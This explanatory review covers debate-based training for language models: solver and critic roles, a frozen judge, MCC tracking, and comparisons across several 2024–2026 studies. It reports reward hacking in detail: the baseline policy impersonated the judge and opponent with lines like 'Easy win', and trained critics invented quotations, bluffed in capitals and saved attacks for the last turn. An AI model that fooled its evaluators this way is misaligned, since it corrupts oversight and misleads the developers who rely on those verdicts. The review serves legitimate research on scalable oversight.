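Envelope sampling searches for a judge's errors before training by letting a copy of the policy exploit them. An opposing critic continues the search throughout training. This second player reads each answer and argues against it before the judge votes, so the judge has a specific objection to check and doesn't have to find every mistake on its own.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this kind of training in 2018 and called it debate. The hope is that true claims are easier to defend than false ones, so models trained to win debates will learn to answer honestly. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael found that judges became 4 percentage points more accurate after the debaters had trained. Training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent brought no such gain. But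 the researchers assigned the answers their debaters defended, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate improves a policy's own answers. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on mathematics problems.

### One model in two roles

The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, much as a new model would if a developer used an older model as its judge.

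A debate has four steps:

1. The policy, as the solver, reasons privately and then writes a solution with a final answer.
2. The same policy, with a different prompt, acts as the opposing critic. It reads the solution, reasons privately and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads the solution and the critique and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
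4. The solver's reward is r, the share of votes in its favor, and the opposing critic's reward is 1 − r.

If six of the eight votes favor the solver, the solver earns a reward of 0.75 and the opposing critic earns 0.25. A critic loses reward in proportion to how far its critique exceeds the word limit. In the baseline, ordinary RLAIF, the judge sees only the solution.

Because the two rewards add up to 1, a trick that raises the solver's reward lowers the opposing critic's, so training favors critiques that expose the trick. For each problem, the training procedure picks one turn at random, samples several versions of it, and updates the policy on that turn alone. About half of each batch therefore trains the solver and half trains the opposing critic. The reward does not use the known answers, which serve only as the gold standard.

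### How the baseline policy fooled its judge

In the baseline, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The policy had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the opponent. These runs had no opponent, although the prompt mentioned one. About 90% of answers contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

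In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile one at a time during the day, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The policy's solution always placed letter 9 first after lunch and counted the subsets of the other seven letters that might remain, giving 2⁷ = 128. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive later in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and summing over all the subsets gives 704.

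Much of the rest of the solution was approval written in other players' voices, including "Bob can't find flaws" and "Easy win" (the prompt calls the opponent Bob). The judge repeated the policy's reasoning step by step and accepted 128.

Tricks like these also spread easily to new problems. The gap between rewards on training and held-out problems was much smaller with the judge than with true labels. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's flaws are similar from problem to problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a policy could learn a trick from a few vulnerable prompts and use it everywhere.

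### Measuring the judge during training

To track the judge, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely its verdicts match the true labels:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, and FN is the number it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and TN is the number it rejects. An MCC of 1 means the verdicts match the labels perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

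An invented example with 70 correct and 30 wrong answers shows why this is useful in a debate.

| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 87% | 0.69 |
| Fooled by the solver | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 72% | 0.20 |
| Fooled by the opposing critic | 14 of 70 | 1 of 30 | 43% | 0.21 |

The judge fooled by the solver is still right 72% of the time, but only because most answers are correct. The judge fooled by the opposing critic has a false-positive rate of just 3% because it rejects almost everything. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is low for both judges.

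In the experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily in the baseline and stayed stable for much longer with debate.

### A slightly higher peak that lasts

On held-out problems, accuracy peaked at 72.6% in the baseline and 74.7% with debate. In a run that used the true labels as the reward, it peaked at 77.3%. Debate therefore recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%

of the accuracy lost by using the judge instead of true labels. That share is a rough estimate, since there was only one run with true labels. At the lower end of that run's 95% interval (75.9%), the share would be about 65%. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is higher than the baseline's, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to one problem as independent.

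The gain of two percentage points is small, but keeping it matters more than its size. The researchers could find the baseline's peak only because they had the correct answers. A developer without them would probably train past the peak and lose much of the improvement. With debate, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed near its peak, so the choice of checkpoint mattered much less.

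Part of this stability may come from training the solver more slowly. The researchers cut the learning rate for debate to a quarter of the baseline's because training two players was less stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Both changes could delay hacking even if the critiques were useless. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds, so they don't show how long a baseline with the lower learning rate would have stayed at its peak performance.

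Another test makes slow training a less likely explanation for the plateau. The researchers had solvers from each checkpoint debate opposing critics from slightly earlier and later checkpoints. Against a fixed opponent, solvers kept improving until about 40% of the way through training, and opposing critics until about 25%. Neither improved consistently after those points, so training seems to have settled.

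### What the critiques contained

Some critiques worked as intended. In one problem, the solver had to find the minimum of an expression in three positive numbers. It found a lower bound for an intermediate quantity, assumed the quantity could reach that bound, and got about 15.86. The opposing critic objected that at this bound the solver's cubic equation has only one real root, but the solution requires three. Therefore no three positive numbers can produce the solver's answer, and the true minimum is about 15.97.

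The judge tried several ways of finding the minimum and failed, but it confirmed the objection about the roots and rejected the solution. This fits the argument for debate, since checking the objection was easier than solving the problem. However, this is a single transcript chosen as an illustration.

Other critiques were quibbles. In a problem about a geometric sequence, the solver gave both correct values, but the opposing critic claimed that the solver had contradicted itself while handling a special case. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the claim. Opposing critics also complained about the wording of problems, for example that a problem didn't specify whether numbers were real or complex. These complaints sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority.

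In most of these runs, the opposing critic was prompted to assess the solution honestly and confirm it if it was correct. Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, because conceding usually meant losing. It behaved the same way when it was prompted only to make the strongest case against the solution.

The reward also overrode the solver's instructions. When Kenton and colleagues told the solver to write convincing solutions with wrong answers, its accuracy started much lower but recovered to a similar peak, with or without debate. In another run, with a weakened judge, they told both the solver and the opposing critic to mislead. The critic kept inventing errors and the judge's verdicts got worse, but the solver's peak accuracy was about the same as in an ordinary debate. A solver can therefore improve even when many critiques are false.

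### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

The researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words to see what happens when the judge can hardly solve the problems itself. They also added a version of debate in which the solver rebuts the critique before the judge votes.

Without an opposing critic, the policy hacked the weakened judge faster than the standard one. As in Wang's comparison of judge sizes, the cause could be either the judge's lower skill or the wider gap between judge and policy. Debate slowed the hacking, and debate with a rebuttal slowed it further. With the rebuttal, the solver's accuracy nearly matched that of a solver trained with the standard judge and no rebuttal. The weakened judge's MCC started lower but declined at about the same rate.

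The rebuttal made no difference with the standard judge in preliminary runs. Kenton and colleagues suggest that its verdicts were already reliable, which left little for a rebuttal to improve.

The debates in front of the weakened judge look much worse than one would expect from the accuracy figures. The opposing critic mostly bluffed. It made up quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and wrote in bold and capitals. In its rebuttals, the solver then used capitals too and accused the critic of misconduct. In a blog post about the study, Kenton and colleagues argue that this is tolerable because a developer would deploy only the solver's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty.

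### When the judge ignores a correct critique

The opposing critic's reward stopped rising early in training, which could mean that the critic was bad at finding errors or that the judge didn't respond to its arguments. To find out which, the researchers froze the solver and used true labels to train a critic in two ways. One version was rewarded for correctly labelling solutions as right or wrong, and learned to do this reasonably well. The other was rewarded when the judge reached the right verdict, and improved only slowly. The policy could therefore learn to recognize wrong answers, but had trouble convincing the judge. The researchers suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy or that its verdict was too hard to change.

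The voting rule may also have made critiques less useful. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solution with a flawed step can still end in the right number. Even after confirming a flaw, the judge might still have to solve the problem itself, which debate should in theory spare a weak judge from doing.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found similar limits in debates between models with no debate training. The judge had to separate correct from incorrect answers to programming problems and visual puzzles. Debate raised its score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and gave no benefit in the other two. It helped only when the opposing critic classified answers better than the judge did without a critique, and when the judge checked the critique's claims instead of summarizing them. A developer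 could test for both conditions before starting a training run, but the judge might still stop checking claims once the critiques become more persuasive.

### Alternatives that failed

Kenton and colleagues also tried several simpler changes, and none of them beat the baseline.

- *Pairwise comparison.* The judge saw two solutions to the same problem and chose the better one, which earned a reward of 1 while the other earned 0. The researchers had hoped that a correct solution would make a wrong one easier to recognize, but the policy hacked this judge faster than the baseline judge. The judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness, and direct comparisons trained the policy towards those preferences more efficiently.
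- *Numbered steps.* The policy had to divide its solution into short numbered steps so that the judge could check one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that the policy spent effort on the format at the expense of the mathematics.
- *Frozen opposing critics.* When an existing model wrote the critiques and did not learn during training, the results were similar to the baseline's or worse.
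- *Draws.* Debates that could end in a draw also did no better than the baseline.

The results for frozen opposing critics and draws come from preliminary experiments, and the researchers give no figures for them. Liu and colleagues' pairwise reasoning judge also failed to prevent hacking, so comparing answers directly seems a weak defence on its own.

### When the opposing critic hacks the judge

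Debate adds a second player with a reason to fool the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer, and the opposing critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge favored long arguments. The solver's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training will probably teach the players to hack the judge unless the developer restricts them.

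If the critic always persuades the judge to reject the solution, the solver can't learn from its reward which solutions are correct. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, so that a correct solution earns 0.5 more on average. If long critiques lower both rates to 2%, the solver earns the same average reward whether or not it solves the problem. Any remaining variation in its reward comes from noise or from styles that the judge happens to accept despite the critique.

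The word limit prevented this collapse in the main runs, but it didn't make the critiques honest. With a limit of 150 words, the opposing critic turned to bold text and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debate. The solver's accuracy still stayed stable. In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues describe critiques that called for a verdict against the solution because of a supposedly catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. They regard this as judge hacking.

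This objection is fundamental because debate is supposed to protect a judge that can't be trusted to resist persuasion, yet the experiment depended on a limit on how persuasive one player could be. The researchers found that limit by trial and error, on problems where they could measure accuracy. A developer working on essays or research plans would have no such measure to help choose the limit.

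A subtle error may also take more than 150 words to explain, in which case a critique within the limit would not convince the judge. This could matter more on long tasks, such as a program of several thousand lines, than it did in contest mathematics. The judge may also have other weaknesses that a short critique can exploit, as the invented quotations in the weakened-judge runs suggest.

In these experiments, the judge rejected many quibbles, and the solver's answers kept their quality despite the bluffing. That supports using debate to train a solver, but a developer couldn't rely on the critiques to identify what is wrong with an answer.

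### Accuracy that rose as the judge got worse

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment and saw the opposing critic take over more completely. They used Qwen3-30B-A3B as the policy and tried two judges, the weaker Llama 3.1 8B and a copy of the policy's starting model. Some debates ended after one critique, while others continued with a rebuttal from the solver and a final reply from the critic.

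The solver's accuracy rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both forms of debate produced a more accurate solver than training without an opposing critic, but a less accurate one than training with true labels. With the stronger judge, the methods' results were hard to tell apart because that judge classified the solutions almost perfectly at the start.

In the longer debates, however, the Llama judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The opposing critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, for example by insisting that a correct solution was not a complete proof. It also learned to agree with the solution in its first critique and then denounce it in its final reply, when the solver could no longer respond. The stronger judge showed the same trend, but more slowly.

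The solver could still learn because Wells and colleagues compared its answers only with others to the same problem, as GRPO does. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 50% of wrong ones, and harsh critiques lower these rates to 45% and 5%. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but a correct solution still earns 0.4 more on average than a wrong one, so the harshness largely cancels out. The harshness would no longer cancel out if the judge rejected everything, as it nearly did in the DeepMind runs without a word limit.

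Several differences could explain why the judge held up better at DeepMind.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Hard contest problems that left the policy room to improve | The two hardest levels of the MATH dataset |
| Policy's private reasoning | Long | At most 768 tokens |
| Length of a critique | At most 50 to 150 words | At most 768 tokens, or over 500 words |
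| Who speaks last | Opposing critic, or solver if there is a rebuttal | Opposing critic |
| Judge's verdicts during debate | Stable for much longer than in the baseline | Increasingly wrong about correct solutions |
| Runs per method | Three or four, and one with true labels | One |

Wells and colleagues attribute the harsh critiques to two features of their debates. The opposing critic always gains by getting a solution rejected, even if the solution is correct, and it always speaks last. But DeepMind's main runs had both features too, so they can't explain the difference between the studies. The word limit is a more likely explanation, because it stopped the opposing critic from winning just by writing more.

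Problem difficulty may also matter. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen policy could already solve most of the MATH problems when it had enough room to reason. If most solutions are correct, an opposing critic has few real errors to find, and false accusations become its main way to earn a reward. On harder problems, it can earn a reward more often with a valid objection.

In DeepMind's study, debate prevented the collapse in accuracy seen in the baseline. The other experiment could not test for this effect, because accuracy was still rising in every run. Wells and colleagues add that they used a single random seed and put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the comparison without an opposing critic. They describe the results as early signs of promise.

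### Letting an external check decide

An opposing critic can't win by making false objections if they are checked by something it can't persuade. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains opposing critics this way. The critic names one probable error in an answer, such as a false claim in a biography or a program's failure on a particular input. An external validator then checks only that point. If the error is real, the critic earns 1 and the policy earns 0. If it isn't, the rewards are reversed.

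One check can be enough because, as in He and colleagues' reward, an answer counts as correct only if it meets every requirement. If R(c) is 1 when the answer meets requirement c and 0 when it doesn't, then

all requirements met = the minimum of R(c) over all c.

If an answer fails any requirement, its minimum score across the requirements is 0. An ideal opposing critic would always name a failed requirement if there were one, so checking only the requirement it names would give the same result as checking all of them. A real critic sometimes names a requirement that the answer meets, even though the answer fails another. If 3 of 30 facts in a biography are wrong, checking one fact at random finds an error 10% of the time, and training the critic is meant to raise that rate.

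For biographies, the validator was FactScore, an automated system that compares claims with Wikipedia. The FactScore is the share of facts that the system marks as correct. The next table gives averages for eight-sentence biographies that Qwen3-8B wrote about people who did not appear in training.

| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | FactScore | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
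| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | None |
| Reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | None |
| Validator checks every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| Opposing critic chooses what to check | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

The opposing critic matched the exhaustive method with fewer than a fifth of the checks. The policy trained with the reward model moved away from its starting point without a comparable gain in accuracy, which the researchers take as evidence of reward hacking.

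However, FactScore provided both the training signal and the final score, so it wasn't an independent gold standard. It also uses a language model to split text into claims and compare them with Wikipedia passages, so it can make errors that a policy could exploit.

The method needed a reliable validator. When Wu and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3-4B with random verdicts instead of the validator's, its FactScore ended at 0.607, slightly below the untrained model's 0.619. Less severe errors did less harm. In programming, where the tests were noisy and incomplete, the method still raised the average score of an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model from 55.1 to 56.6. Training on a fixed set of tests used about ten times as many problems and raised the score to 55.9.

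### Whether the opposing critic has to keep learning

The studies disagree on whether a frozen opposing critic would work as well as a trained one. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, used best-of-n sampling instead of training, with up to 20 answers to each of 10 programming questions. When they picked the answers that the judge rated highest, the judge's ratings rose while accuracy fell. Adding a critique from an ordinary model removed this effect. Optimizing the critiques as well gave small further gains that were not statistically significant.

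During training, a policy can learn to avoid the opposing critic's objections, which it can't do under best-of-n sampling. Wu and colleagues froze the opposing critic in one of their programming runs, and the share of its proposed tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds. When the critic kept learning, the share stayed above 39%. The frozen critic had started to repeat minor variations of earlier tests, and the policy avoided them by writing simpler or shorter programs instead of fixing the bugs.

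Letting the opposing critic learn, rather than freezing it, had a small effect on the final policy. On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems, the policy solved 93.3% with the learning critic and 92.1% with the frozen one, a difference of two problems.

In biographies, freezing the opposing critic gave a slightly higher FactScore (0.825 compared with 0.817), but the policy achieved this by writing less. Its biographies contained 17.8 correct facts and 3.8 wrong ones, compared with 21.6 and 4.8 when the critic kept learning. By late in training, only about 19% of the facts that the frozen critic challenged were wrong, compared with about 40% for the learning critic. Since roughly 18% of all the facts in the test biographies were wrong for the policy trained with the frozen critic, that critic had apparently become little better than random at finding errors.

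These results and DeepMind's failed runs with frozen opposing critics suggest that training the opposing critic helps when the policy has time to adapt. But Wells and colleagues mention forthcoming work in which a frozen critic may do better than a trained one. That would make sense in debates decided by a judge, where training also teaches the critic to bluff. Bluffing earns no reward from an external validator, so the case for continued training is stronger there.

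### Tasks without an external check

A validator can only confirm objections it can test. It can compare a date with an encyclopedia or run a program on an input, but it can't establish that an essay's argument is weak or that a summary leaves out the most important point. Wu and colleagues expect their method to extend to stories and scientific writing. For a story, though, the validator would probably be another language model, and both players could then learn to exploit its errors.

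Programs may still be able to check parts of a critique. A text search would have caught the quotations that the opposing critic invented for DeepMind's weakened judge. A calculator could confirm a claimed arithmetic error, and a program could look up a cited source. The developer could then penalize false claims and leave only the remaining objections to the judge. An opposing critic might respond by making vaguer objections that no program can test, so the developer would also have to limit the reward for those.

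Wells and colleagues suggest two changes that need no external check. The first is to penalize the opposing critic heavily when the solver can show that a critique is spurious. The second is to have both players write their final statements at the same time, so that neither can save an attack for the end. Wells and colleagues don't yet know whether such changes would make debate robust or only replace one trick with another.

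Kenton and colleagues propose testing debate on open-ended tasks by using a stronger judge, kept out of training, as the gold standard. But Liu and colleagues trained policies that fooled such a judge, so people would still have to read a sample of the answers.
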